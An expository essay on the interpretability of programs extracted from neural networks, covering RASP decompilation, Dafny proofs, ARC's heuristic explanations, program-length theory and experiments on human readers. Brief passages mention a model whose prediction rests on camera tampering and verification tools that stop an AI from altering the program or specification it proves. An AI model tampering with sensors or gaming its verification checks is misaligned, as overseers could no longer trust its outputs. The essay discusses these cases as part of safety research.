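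Anyone who can add and subtract can also simulate the other program, but the trace gives little idea of what it is for. The column for d helps. It starts at 483 and then falls short of 483 by 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and 20, so

d = 483 − (sum of the last five inputs)

The output line makes sense once the reader knows that the program stores the sum as a number d that falls as the sum rises, so −d + 483 recovers the sum. Adding this explanation as an annotation makes the program longer without changing what it computes.

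It does not explain why d has the right value. For that, the reader needs to know that b − e + 11 is the sum of the last four inputs. The rule for d then becomes

new d = 483 − [(b − e + 11) + x]

which takes the last four inputs, adds the new one, and subtracts the total from 483. With some algebra, the same can be done for every variable. If x₀ is the newest input, x₁ the one before it, and so on back to x₄, then

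a = 198 − x₁ − x₂

b = x₀ + 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 11

c = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3

d = 483 − (x₀ + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

e = x₁ + x₄

The normalised program keeps x₀ to x₄ in separate variables, while the other program keeps five mixtures of them. The normalisers use this freedom to mix hidden values. The paper's appendix prints the same program with different starting values (198, −10, −2, 482 and 1). According to the key, these describe a history in which x₄ was 1 and the other inputs were 0. That 1 drops out at the first step, so the outputs are the same.

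The two programs have almost the same number of lines, but the normalised program has 10 terms in its update and output rules, compared with 22 for the other, and no constants, compared with six. A measure of description length that counts terms and constants would rank it as clearly shorter. The simpler program is also the more readable one here, and the example counts against using the number of lines to measure length. The paper's main text reports no test of human readers, so the evidence for better readability is each reader's own experience of trying both programs.

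### Programs from transformers

Michaud and colleagues listed transformers among the architectures to try next. Transformers do not update a hidden state in a loop, so Python loops fit them awkwardly. Researchers instead use RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to a transformer's. A "select" operation scores how relevant each earlier position in a text is to the current one. An "aggregate" operation averages information from those positions according to the scores, and "element-wise" operations transform the result at each position separately.

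*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes how some researchers compile RASP programs into transformers, while others restrict training so that the finished weights always correspond to a valid program. Both methods give the network a readable program by design. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead start from small transformers that they trained in the ordinary way.

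The method first translates the whole network into its own dialect of RASP. The translation is exact if a linear operation can replace layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations. The resulting program is also enormous, because every path that information can take through the network gets its own variable, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. For finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer transformer became 56 lines of code and a four-layer transformer became 16,201,616.

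Huang and colleagues then remove parts of the program that have little effect on the output and, where they can, replace matrices of learned numbers with ready-made primitives such as "select the matching token". Both programs shrank to three lines. The short version calculates each character's share of the string and uses the shares directly as scores, so it outputs the most frequent character.

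Once shortened, the program no longer matches the network exactly. Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the short program agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs, where agreeing on an input means making the same prediction at every position that training covered. This is a demanding test of each input, but a successful program can still disagree with the network on up to one input in ten.

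Whether the researchers could extract a program depended on how well the network had learned the task. They trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. Networks learned to handle the longer inputs on eight algorithmic tasks, and the researchers could decompile networks for all eight. They could not decompile any for the three tasks on which every network failed at the longer inputs. With formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a fixed rule, they succeeded on 9 of the 14 languages that networks had learned to handle at greater lengths, and on none of the three where networks failed to generalise. They conclude that networks that generalise to longer inputs often contain a short program, while the others may rely on a tangle of heuristics that has none.

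A failed extraction is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the method has limits. It recovered programs for balanced brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep, but failed at depth 3 because the linear replacement for layer normalisation did not work in that network. Nothing about the task suggests that depth 3 should be harder to describe than depth 4 or 12.

The bracket programs also show how much a single line can contain. The program for depth 4 has four lines, and the second applies an element-wise operation to the shares of opening and closing brackets. None of the primitives matched this operation, so the line stands for a learned function with no written formula. Huang and colleagues worked out its meaning from its outputs on 11 sample inputs. An opening bracket is allowed while fewer than four are unclosed, a closing bracket is allowed if any are unclosed, and the string may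 end only when all are closed. The four lines don't state this rule, which is the main thing a reader wants to know.

Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple RASP program could describe an entire language model, because its training data is so varied. They think it more plausible that such models contain short programs for particular subtasks.

### Running, testing and proving an unread program

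People can use a program that nobody has read. Someone who has no idea what b stands for can still get correct answers from the version of the five-input sum without normalisers. They can also test the program, and sometimes testing is enough to show that it is always correct. The binary adder takes two ten-bit numbers, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible pairs, and a computer can check them all. With two 64-bit numbers there are 2¹²⁸ pairs, which is too many to check, so showing that an adder is correct for all of them requires a proof.

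Michaud and colleagues proved the ten-bit adder correct using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what must be true before a program runs (the precondition) and after it finishes (the postcondition). For a loop, the programmer usually supplies an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the example of a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n. The postcondition is that the result equals n(n + 1)/2, and the invariant is that the running total equals i(i + 1)/2 after i passes. Dafny checks that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition when the loop ends.

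The researchers translated the adder's Python program into Dafny, with the postcondition that its result equals Dafny's own ten-bit addition. Dafny verified this for all inputs, so someone who trusts Dafny can rely on the translated program without understanding how it works. But the researchers had to understand the adder well enough to supply an invariant that defines when the carry is 1. A proof for the five-input sum would need the facts about all five variables listed in the key above. An invariant about d alone would fail because the new d depends on b and e.

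Language models can now do much of this work. In *DafnyPro*, Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced correct proofs for 86% of the programs in a benchmark with their tool, 16 percentage points more than without it. The tool blocks any change to the logic of the program being verified. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), AI agents also translate Python into Dafny before searching for a proof or refutation, with similar safeguards against changing the task. With such tools, a program extracted from a network could be proved correct without anyone understanding the program or the proof.

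In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building powerful AI systems that provably satisfy requirements written by humans. They call this the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence, and they point out that people could demand a safety proof for each action even from an "inscrutable" AI. Tegmark also co-wrote the MIPS paper, which names provably safe systems as its long-term aim. Extraction matters for this plan because a short program with integer variables is far easier to verify than a network's weights. But a proof about the program applies to the network only as far as the two agree, and for the networks in the benchmark, the evidence of agreement comes from tests.

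Under this plan, people need to understand the specification, the formal statement of what the program should do, instead of the program. They could misunderstand even the adder's specification. It calls for ten-bit addition, which discards the final carry, so the verified program is correct when it returns 0 for 1,023 + 1. Someone who had only heard that the adder was proved correct would expect 1,024. Michaud and colleagues write that the adder "correctly adds *any* binary numbers", but their proof requires exactly ten bits.

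A specification can also be as obscure as the program. Besides the comparison with ordinary ten-bit addition, the Dafny code contains a postcondition that defines each output bit with a nested logical formula. A person who understands neither the formula nor the program would learn from a proof only that the two agree. They could not tell whether the formula describes addition or something slightly different, or whether it omits a case they care about. The safeguards in the automated tools stop an AI from replacing the specification, but they do not help if the specification was already wrong. For many tasks that people give networks, such as recognising a cat, nobody has a formal specification that is independent of examples.

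### Explanations that no person has to follow

A specification of a network's outputs also leaves out why the network produces them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that develops theoretical methods for making AI systems safe, gives the example of a model that predicts a camera will show a smiling face. The model may base this on a prediction that a person will be there, or on a prediction that someone will tamper with the camera. The output is the same in both cases, so only an explanation of the internal steps can distinguish them.

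ARC's 2022 paper *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that an explanation of a model's behaviour need not be one that people can understand. Finding one they can understand is likely to be much harder than finding any explanation at all. If researchers could define "explanation" mathematically, a computer could search for one while it trains the model. An explanation of some behaviour of GPT-3 might then have as many as 175 billion parameters, the same number as the model, which is far too many for a person but not for an automatic search. ARC adds that an explanation may even be longer than what it explains. The rules of the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off, take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a regularity in the game might require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells.

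ARC also thinks that proof is too strict a standard for large networks, because it requires the worst-case assumptions that weakened the guarantees in Gross and colleagues' compact proofs. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes "heuristic explanations", which assume there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. Mathematicians reason this way when they estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, which nobody has proved. Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic explanation can be overturned by new evidence.

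To score these explanations, ARC adds up two quantities in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

One example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each output is as uncertain as a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits. Stating that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, takes 1 bit and lowers the total to about 107. Stating that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other half explains the result completely and brings the total to 23 bits. A person can easily follow this explanation, but the score does not depend on whether anyone can.

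Finding such explanations has proved difficult even in tiny networks. ARC's *AlgZoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters* reports that the largest network its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They also put substantial effort into a recurrent network with 432 parameters, which finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They found that some of its neurons track the largest of the numbers seen so far, leaving one out. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but this didn't tell them what algorithm the trained network uses, and they still couldn't calculate its accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by running it on random samples.

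One critic of ARC's research plan doubted that a single mathematical theory of explanation could replace "story-centric" methods, in which researchers find a suitable language for each phenomenon. ARC replied that those methods have so far rarely outperformed simple alternatives on practical tasks. Its own approach is also unproven. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the organisation, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that good explanations very likely exist for everything a network does. He thinks the chance that finding them is tractable is less than 50%, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

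## Why a short program can be hard to reason about

The 432-parameter network that still puzzles ARC's researchers would fit on a page or two, and anyone with a calculator can follow all of its arithmetic. Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, borrows a term from a study of particle-physics software and calls a program "algorithmically transparent" if a person can follow the sequence of instructions as it runs. Petricek adds that this does not help people much in understanding the program. Theoretical computer science offers several reasons why, and they apply to short programs as much as to long ones.

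### The language of the description

The length of a program depends on the language, and the invariance theorem limits how much. Let U and V be two general-purpose computers with different programming languages. There is a constant c such that, for every object x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where K_U(x) and K_V(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs that output x on each computer. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved this independently in the 1960s. The proof is to write an interpreter for V's language in U's language. With this interpreter in front of it, the shortest V program for x also runs on U. The interpreter is the same whatever x is, and c is its length.

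Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) applies the invariance theorem to LISP and Python. For any string, the lengths of the shortest programs in the two languages differ by at most a fixed amount. This amount may be large, but it becomes irrelevant for long enough strings. *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the choice of machine "a fundamental problem" for short strings. A difference of 500 bits hardly matters for a description of several gigabytes, but it can change which of two programs is shorter if their lengths are 2,000 and 2,400 bits.

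The constant can even change which of two networks has the shorter program. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (Delahaye and Zenil, 2008) describes how someone could "bury" the complexity of a program inside the language. Suppose the shortest program for network A takes 5,000 bits in language U, and the shortest for network B takes 2,000. We can design a language V with two rules. If a program starts with 0, V drops the 0 and runs the rest as a U program. The one-digit program 1 runs the 5,000-bit program for A, which is built into V. In V, network A takes 1 bit and network B takes 2,001. The invariance theorem still holds, with c = 4,999. But a person who reads the one-bit program learns nothing about A without also studying V.

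V is a contrived language, but every powerful primitive does something similar on a smaller scale. In Python, a single call to the sorting function stands for hundreds of lines of code. Readers who know what sorting is can use the result without seeing those lines. They don't have this advantage with Huang and colleagues' four-line bracket program, because one of its lines stands for an unfamiliar learned function.

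There are limits to how much complexity a language can hide. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports that Kolmogorov expected program lengths in reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. Seiller's counting argument also applies to every language, so none can give everything a short description. Researchers can also count the definitions of special primitives as part of a program's length. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) treats the instructions for decompressing a string as part of its compressed length. If we count the program hidden in V this way, network A again takes about 5,000 bits.

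### Redundancy that readers use

Even in a fixed and familiar language, a program of minimal length has an awkward property, which is that it is itself almost incompressible. Suppose p is the shortest program for x and has n bits, and that some program q, which is s bits shorter, outputs p. Then "run q, and run whatever it outputs" is also a program for x. If the extra instruction takes d bits, this program has n − s + d bits. It can't be shorter than p, so

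n − s + d ≥ n, and therefore s ≤ d

Since d is the same for every x, nobody can compress a shortest program by more than a small constant number of bits. The program's bits therefore have no more pattern than a typical sequence of coin tosses.

Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, sees incompressibility as a virtue in a program. He treats the programs that output x as rival explanations of x, and argues that a program that could be compressed by s bits contains s bits of ad hoc assumptions. This is a reasonable way to choose between hypotheses about where x came from. But the chosen program may not be the easiest to read, because readers use redundancy to check their understanding. A misprint in an English sentence usually produces a word that does not exist, so the reader notices it, whereas a misprint in a code without redundancy produces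 another valid program.

The sign function is a small example. It returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. Programmers normally write these as three cases. The last case adds little information, since a number that is neither positive nor negative must be zero, but it lets a reader compare the program with the definition line by line.

In *Superoptimizer*, Massalin (1987) looked for the shortest machine-code version with a program that tries every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until one gives the right answers on a set of test inputs. A standard compiler turned the three cases into nine instructions for a Motorola 68020 processor. Most programmers would need eight, and clever ones could manage with six, but the superoptimizer found a program with four.

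The program uses two registers, d0 and d1, which each store a 32-bit number, and a carry flag, which is a single bit. An addition sets the carry to 1 if a digit spills over the left end of the register, and a subtraction sets it to 1 if it has to borrow. The input x starts in d0, and d1 can contain anything. The instructions are:

1. Add d0 to itself.
2. Subtract both d1 and the carry from d1.
3. Replace d0 with 0 − d0 − carry.
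4. Add both d1 and the carry to d1.

The answer is then in d1. For the inputs 5, 0 and −5, the registers and the carry take these values:

| After instruction | x = 5 | x = 0 | x = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d0 = 10, carry = 0 | d0 = 0, carry = 0 | d0 = −10, carry = 1 |
| 2 | d1 = 0, carry = 0 | d1 = 0, carry = 0 | d1 = −1, carry = 1 |
| 3 | d0 = −10, carry = 1 | d0 = 0, carry = 0 | d0 = 9, carry = 1 |
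| 4 | d1 = 1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = −1 |

The computer stores negative numbers with a 1 as their leftmost digit, so doubling a negative number moves that 1 into the carry. The second instruction then sets d1 to minus the carry, whatever d1 was before. The third leaves the −10 or the 9 in d0, but the program uses only the carry, which is now 1 unless x was zero. The last instruction doubles d1 and adds the carry.

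Massalin calls this logic "really convoluted", and even a good explanation of it can mislead. In Massalin's explanation, the third instruction sets the carry if and only if d0 was nonzero. For the most negative 32-bit number, −2,147,483,648, the first instruction leaves d0 at zero. A reader who takes "d0" to mean its value just before the third instruction would expect a carry of 0 and a final answer of −2. The program returns −1, because the carry from the first instruction is still set after the second and makes the third borrow. The automatic tests covered every integer from −1,024 to 1,024, so they did not include this case. Massalin relied on inspecting the finished programs by hand.

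Another of Massalin's programs converts a two-digit decimal number into ordinary binary. The two digits are in separate halves of a byte, so for 47 the byte contains 16 × 4 + 7 = 71. The obvious method is to multiply 4 by 10 and add 7. The six-instruction program instead isolates the 64 that comes from the first digit, divides it by 8, and subtracts the result three times, which gives 71 − 24 = 47. With H for the first digit and L for the second, the reason is

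16H + L − 3 × (16H / 8) = 10H + L

A programmer who has seen this line will find the program easy to follow, but the line itself is not in the program.

But the shortest program is not always the hardest to read. On the Intel 8086 processor, three instructions can compute the sign function. The first sets another register to −1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The next negates x, which sets the carry unless x is zero, and the last doubles the other register and adds the carry. This program is shorter than Motorola's and easier to follow, because it uses a single instruction where Motorola's uses a trick. Readers can also learn such tricks. Massalin noticed that several of the programs extract a sign by doubling a number and then subtracting a register from itself with the carry. Someone who recognises this pair of instructions can read it as one step. Experiments would be needed to measure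 how much dense code slows people down.

### Short programs that take a long time to run

Description length also does not measure running time. Bennett's logical depth measures how much computation it takes to produce an object from a nearly minimal description. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that outputs it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. Any program for a deep object that can't be compressed much must therefore run for a long time.

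A deep object has a short description that takes a long time to unpack. Depth is different from Kolmogorov complexity. Grünwald's sequence of repeated 0001s is shallow because its short program prints it quickly. His coin tosses have no short program, but they are also shallow, because the program that quotes them in full is fast and about as short as any program for them can be. Proving that a particular object is deep is possible but takes exponential computation, and Bennett points out that nobody can prove that an object is shallow.

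A complete list of the best moves in chess is probably deep. *An Analogy for Interpretability*, an online essay, describes a tiny program that would produce it by building a tree of every possible game. There are 20 possible first moves, 400 ways to play the first two and 8,902 ways to play the first three, and the tree keeps growing at roughly this rate. The program marks each finished game as a win, a loss or a draw, then works backwards, giving each earlier position the best result available to the player whose turn it is. Almost anyone can understand this method, but no computer could finish the calculation. The essay concludes that low Kolmogorov complexity does not automatically make a system interpretable, because a person would have to fit the entire tree into their head to understand how the program wins.

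That conclusion is too strong for one of the four abilities. Someone who has read the method can explain why it works and be sure that the program will never lose a game it could have drawn. But they can't simulate the program or say what makes a particular move good.

The Collatz rule takes a positive integer, halves it if it is even, and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. A program can repeat this until it reaches 1, and then output 1. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The program is easy to simulate by hand, but some numbers take many steps. The number 26 reaches 1 in 10 steps, while 27 takes 111 steps and climbs to 9,232 on the way.

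People have used computers to check every starting number up to 2.36 × 10²¹, and all of them reach 1. Nobody has proved that every positive integer does. "Always outputs 1" would be a very short description of the program's behaviour, but it is still a conjecture. A person can know every line of the program and run it correctly on any number they are likely to try, without knowing whether it runs forever on some other number.

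A single pass through a network takes a fixed number of steps, so it always finishes. Researchers can also penalize descriptions for running time, or reject any that take much longer to run than the network itself. This would exclude both the chess program and a network's training code, but it would not remove the difficulty that the Collatz rule illustrates. If we stopped the Collatz program after 10,000 steps and had it report whether it had reached 1, it would always finish quickly. But nobody knows how to find out, without an enormous search, whether some 100-digit number makes it report a failure.

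### Questions about what a program does

No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it always outputs 1. By Rice's theorem, the same is true of every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

Bédard introduces the proof with programs that add 1 to a number. It relies on an earlier result of Turing's, that no procedure can tell for every program and input whether the program will eventually finish. Suppose we had a checker that could recognise every program that adds 1. To find out whether a program T finishes on an input j, we could write a new program:

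*On input n, run T on j and ignore the result. Then output n + 1.*

The new program adds 1 to every number if T finishes on j, and never outputs anything if T runs forever. The checker's answer for the new program would therefore reveal whether T finishes, which contradicts Turing's result. The same construction works for other properties. The new program is only slightly longer than T and j together, so keeping programs short does not generally avoid the problem.

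The theorem rules out a single procedure for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular one, as Michaud and colleagues did with their ten-bit adder. The theorem also does not apply to a network with a fixed number of inputs of limited precision, because a computer could in principle try every combination of input values. In practice, there can be too many to try, since even a 28-by-28 image whose pixels are either black or white has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, or about 10²³⁶.

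*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) studies this trade-off for logical formulas whose variables are true or false. It compares more than a dozen languages for writing such formulas by how compact they are and by which questions a computer can answer quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's size. Two of the languages are conjunctive normal form (CNF) and ordered binary decision diagrams (OBDDs).

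A CNF formula is a list of conditions that must all hold. Each condition requires at least one of several things to be true, as in

(a or b) and (not-a or c)

An OBDD is a flow chart that tests one variable at a time, always in the same order, until it reaches "true" or "false". An OBDD for this formula tests a first. If a is true, the answer is the value of c; otherwise, it is the value of b.

The flow chart makes it easy to count the inputs for which the formula is true. From the question about c, half of the inputs lead to "true", and the same holds for b. The question about a sends half of the inputs each way, so half of all inputs, four out of eight, make the formula true. A computer can do this for any OBDD by visiting each question once. With a CNF formula, a choice that satisfies one condition may violate another, and the known general methods can take exponentially long. The two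 languages differ on most of the questions that Darwiche and Marquis consider:

| Question | Quick from CNF? | Quick from an OBDD? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formula true for every input? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it true for any input? | No | Yes |
| Does it imply a given "at least one of these" condition? | No | Yes |
| Are two formulas equivalent? | No | Yes |
| For how many inputs is it true? | No | Yes |

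Each "no" assumes that P ≠ NP, which is the widely held but unproved belief that many well-known search problems have no quick solution.

Darwiche and Marquis also show that neither language is always more compact. One example is a formula that is true when an odd number of its 20 variables are true. An OBDD needs only 39 questions, because it only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. A CNF formula needs 524,288 conditions, one to exclude each combination with an even count.

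With one variable for each square, a CNF formula needs 7,620 conditions to say that 20 rooks are placed on a 20-by-20 chessboard with no two in the same row or column. The conditions require a rook in every row and forbid every pair that would attack each other. An OBDD that reads the board row by row has to keep track of which columns already have a rook. After ten rows there are 184,756 possible sets of occupied columns, and each requires its own question. The number of questions grows exponentially with the board's width, whatever order the squares are read in.

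So the CNF formula for the rooks is much shorter, and a person can summarise it in a sentence, but it is the wrong choice for someone who needs quick answers to the other questions in the table. Darwiche and Marquis recommend listing the questions first, then choosing the most compact language that allows quick answers to them. A plain list of all the inputs that make a formula true is among the easiest forms to query, but it is less compact than an OBDD.

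A language that lets a computer answer questions quickly may not suit a person. Darwiche and Marquis distinguish languages that people can read and write fairly easily, such as CNF, from languages designed for answering questions. They note that the most powerful of these question-answering languages are unsuitable for people to interpret directly. An OBDD with 184,756 questions in one layer is an extreme case. Cryptographers also study obfuscation, which means rewriting a program to conceal how it works while preserving its outputs.

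### Whether trained networks are worst cases

Several of these arguments rely on programs chosen because they are difficult. Some interpretability researchers reply that nobody trains a network to be obscure. The training data comes from a world that people already describe with reusable concepts, such as wheels and faces. The architecture limits how a network can combine information, since each layer works only with what earlier layers have computed. Training changes the weights in small steps, which favours parts that are useful on their own or improve the results when added one at a time. All of this should push networks towards a modular structure, in which separate parts do separate jobs.

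Researchers have found understandable descriptions of some parts of neural networks. A small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding angles. In InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, a unit that responds to cars gets its input from units that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. But these are among the field's clearest successes, and researchers have not been able to describe many other parts of networks this way. Some also argue that a network is already a compressed description of its data, with many features squeezed into relatively few neurons. If so, the network may have lost some of the redundancy that would have helped a reader understand it.

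The reply does weaken the argument from Rice's theorem, which assumes that we need a procedure that works for all programs. It also makes obfuscation less of a concern, since ordinary training has no step that rewards hiding a computation. And it gives some reason to doubt that trained networks will often contain puzzles as hard as the Collatz conjecture.

Darwiche and Marquis show how modularity can help. They call a formula decomposable if, wherever it joins parts with "and", those parts share no variables. A computer can quickly tell whether some input makes such a formula true, because it can check each part separately. Several other restrictions they consider do not have this effect on their own. But networks are modular in a looser sense. InceptionV1 uses the same edge detectors for wheels and faces, so its parts share inputs and the result does not carry over directly.

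The arguments about language and redundancy do not depend on worst cases. Researchers choose the language and its primitives, so even a tidy network can get a description that hides most of the computation in a single line. A network's structure may also be missing from its shortest description. Massalin's superoptimizer started from a function with three clear cases and produced a program in which none of them is visible. A search for the shortest program will merge two parts whenever this saves an instruction, even if the network keeps them cleanly separate.

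Running time also remains a problem when researchers minimise only length, because the search may select the code that trained a modular network instead of a longer description of the network's parts.

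## Experiments on program length and human readers

Researchers who extract programs from networks usually judge readability by reading the programs on their own. Psychologists and computer scientists have instead measured how well other people handle descriptions of different lengths. Their experiments mostly used small logical rules or ordinary code, and mostly tested simulatability, which is whether a reader can work out the output for a given input. Few tested whether readers could predict errors, make changes or explain why the rule or code works.

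### Learning a concept from examples

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman asked 215 people to learn imaginary species of amoeba. The amoebas differed in three or four features with two possible values each, such as the size and shading of their nuclei. A participant saw every possible amoeba at once, sorted into members and non-members of a species, for 10 to 20 seconds. The amoebas then appeared one at a time in random order, and the participant classified each as a member or non-member.

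Feldman compared the results with each species' Boolean complexity, which is the length of the shortest formula that picks out its members using "and", "or" and "not". The length is the number of times the formula mentions a feature. Suppose a means that the nuclei are large, b that they are dark and c that they are round. A prime means "not" and a plus sign means "or". One easy species consists of the four amoebas with small nuclei:

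a′b′c′ + a′b′c + a′bc′ + a′bc = a′

The list on the left has 12 mentions. Since b and c occur in every combination, they make no difference, and the formula shrinks to a single mention. A hard species consists of the amoebas that have either none or exactly two of the three features:

a′b′c′ + a′bc + ab′c + abc′ = a′(b′c′ + bc) + a(b′c + bc′)

Changing any one feature now moves an amoeba into or out of the species, so no feature can be left out of the formula. The shorter formula still has 10 mentions of features.

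Across 41 types of concept, people made more mistakes as Boolean complexity increased. Complexity and which group was labeled "examples" together explained about half of the variation in performance (R² = 0.50). People did better when the smaller group had that label, even though a formula and its negation have the same complexity. Two descriptions of equal length can therefore differ in difficulty depending on which cases they present as the examples.

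Feldman also claims an exact match with an experiment from 1961, in which Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins compared six types of concept with three features and four members. They found the first type easiest, the second harder, the next three harder still and about equal, and the sixth hardest. Feldman gives the lengths as 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10. But finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable in general, so Feldman used approximate techniques, and they missed shorter formulas in two cases. For the third type, Feldman has

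a′(bc)′ + ab′c

with six mentions, but a′c′ + b′c picks out the same amoebas with four. The fourth type needs only five, as in a′(b′ + c′) + b′c′. With these corrections the lengths are 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10, so the second and third types should be equally difficult, which is not what people experienced. The easiest and hardest types stay where they were, so the broad trend survives.

The choice of language matters here too. If XOR is a primitive, the rule for the hard species needs only three mentions of features, and in English it can be described as "an even number of the three features". But people found this species the hardest of the six, which suggests that they were not looking for rules in such a language. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) place Feldman's work in a tradition that writes a concept as a combination of simple perceptual features and then measures its complexity.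 This approach works for amoebas because the experimenter chose the features.

Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, calls the result important but asks how far it extends beyond Boolean concepts. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, partly answered this question by testing a wide range of two-dimensional concepts, some regular and some highly irregular. They report that MDL accounts well for people's performance on both.

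Participants in Feldman's experiment had to discover a rule from examples and remember it, without reading a formula, whereas someone with an extracted program already has the rule.

### Reading learned programs

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, compared learning from examples with reading a program. They used logic programs, which define relations in terms of other relations. This one defines p:

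p(X, Y) if p1(X, Z) and p1(Z, Y)

p1(X, Y) if father(X, Y)

p1(X, Y) if mother(X, Y)

A reader who works through the program will find that p1 means "parent" and p means "grandparent". p1 is an invented predicate, a relation that the program defines for its own use, and is a small example of an abstraction.

In one experiment, the researchers disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in imaginary chemistry. They tested 43 students of cognitive science with a good background in logic and in Prolog, the language of the programs. They asked 22 of them to work out the rule from examples. Only 13 attempted an answer, and one got it right. The other 21 students in this group averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7 when applying the rule to new cases. They then read a program produced by a learning system called Metagol, and their average rose to 5.24. Practice with the questions cannot explain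 much of the improvement, because a second group that read the program without first trying the examples averaged 4.33.

So a program can let people simulate a rule that they could not discover themselves. Muggleton and colleagues present this as the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning, the AI researcher Donald Michie's term for machine learning that teaches people to perform better than they do by studying the data. The experiment did not compare programs of different lengths, but another in the same paper did.

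In that experiment, 78 students who had taken a course in Prolog answered seven questions about each of four family relations. Each student saw two of the programs with the invented predicate for "parent" and two without it. Muggleton and colleagues measure a program's length by counting its predicates, functions and variables each time they occur. The table applies this count to the four programs and gives the average score over all the students:

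| Relation | Length without invented predicate | Length with it | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 4.2 |

The invented predicate makes the great-grandparent program four times shorter. Without it, the program needs eight rules, one for each sequence of mothers and fathers over three generations. The shorter version helped only in the most difficult condition, where "father" and "mother" had the meaningless names q1 and q2 and students had not yet tried to say what the program meant. In that condition it raised the score by about 1.6 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). Most students did well on this relation anyway, so there was little room for improvement.

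Students scored lowest on the ancestor program, although it is much shorter than the long great-grandparent program. The ancestor program is recursive, meaning it defines a relation partly in terms of itself: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or if X is a parent of some Z who is an ancestor of Y. To check a distant ancestor, a reader has to apply the rule several times and remember where they are in the chain. The rule adds to the program's length only once, however often the reader has to use it. Fatigue may also have contributed, because every student saw the ancestor program last.

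Students who could say what a program meant answered more questions correctly. For the ancestor relation, those who named it correctly averaged 5.75, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. Finding a name may not have made the questions easier, though, because students who had to suggest a name before answering did no better than those who did so afterwards. Perhaps the students who understood the program were better at both tasks. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students, however, about a third made notes, and some of the notes showed that students had named the predicates before answering without being told to.

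### The cognitive window

A correct program can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) propose that a learned program helps only within a "cognitive window". The program must be simple enough to learn, and applying it must take less mental effort than solving the problem from the basic rules.

For the first bound, they imagine a person searching through all the programs that could be built from the same parts. If there are m templates for a rule, p primitives, at most j conditions in each rule and n rules in the program, the number of candidates is

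mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

because each rule requires a choice of template and then a choice of primitive for each of up to 1 + j places. In their experiment, m is 4 and both p and j are 2, which gives 32 possibilities per rule. A program of two rules has about a thousand candidates, one of four rules has about a million, and one of seven rules has about 34 billion.

The second bound concerns running the program. Ai and colleagues add up the symbols in every expression that a person would have to evaluate to reach an answer. This total can be large even for a short program, as with the ancestor relation. Michie had earlier suggested a "human window" of programs that people can understand, which *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes as a balance between storage and computation. The chess program that builds a tree of every possible game is outside this window because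 it takes too much computation. A list of the best move in every position would also be outside it, because it would take too much storage.

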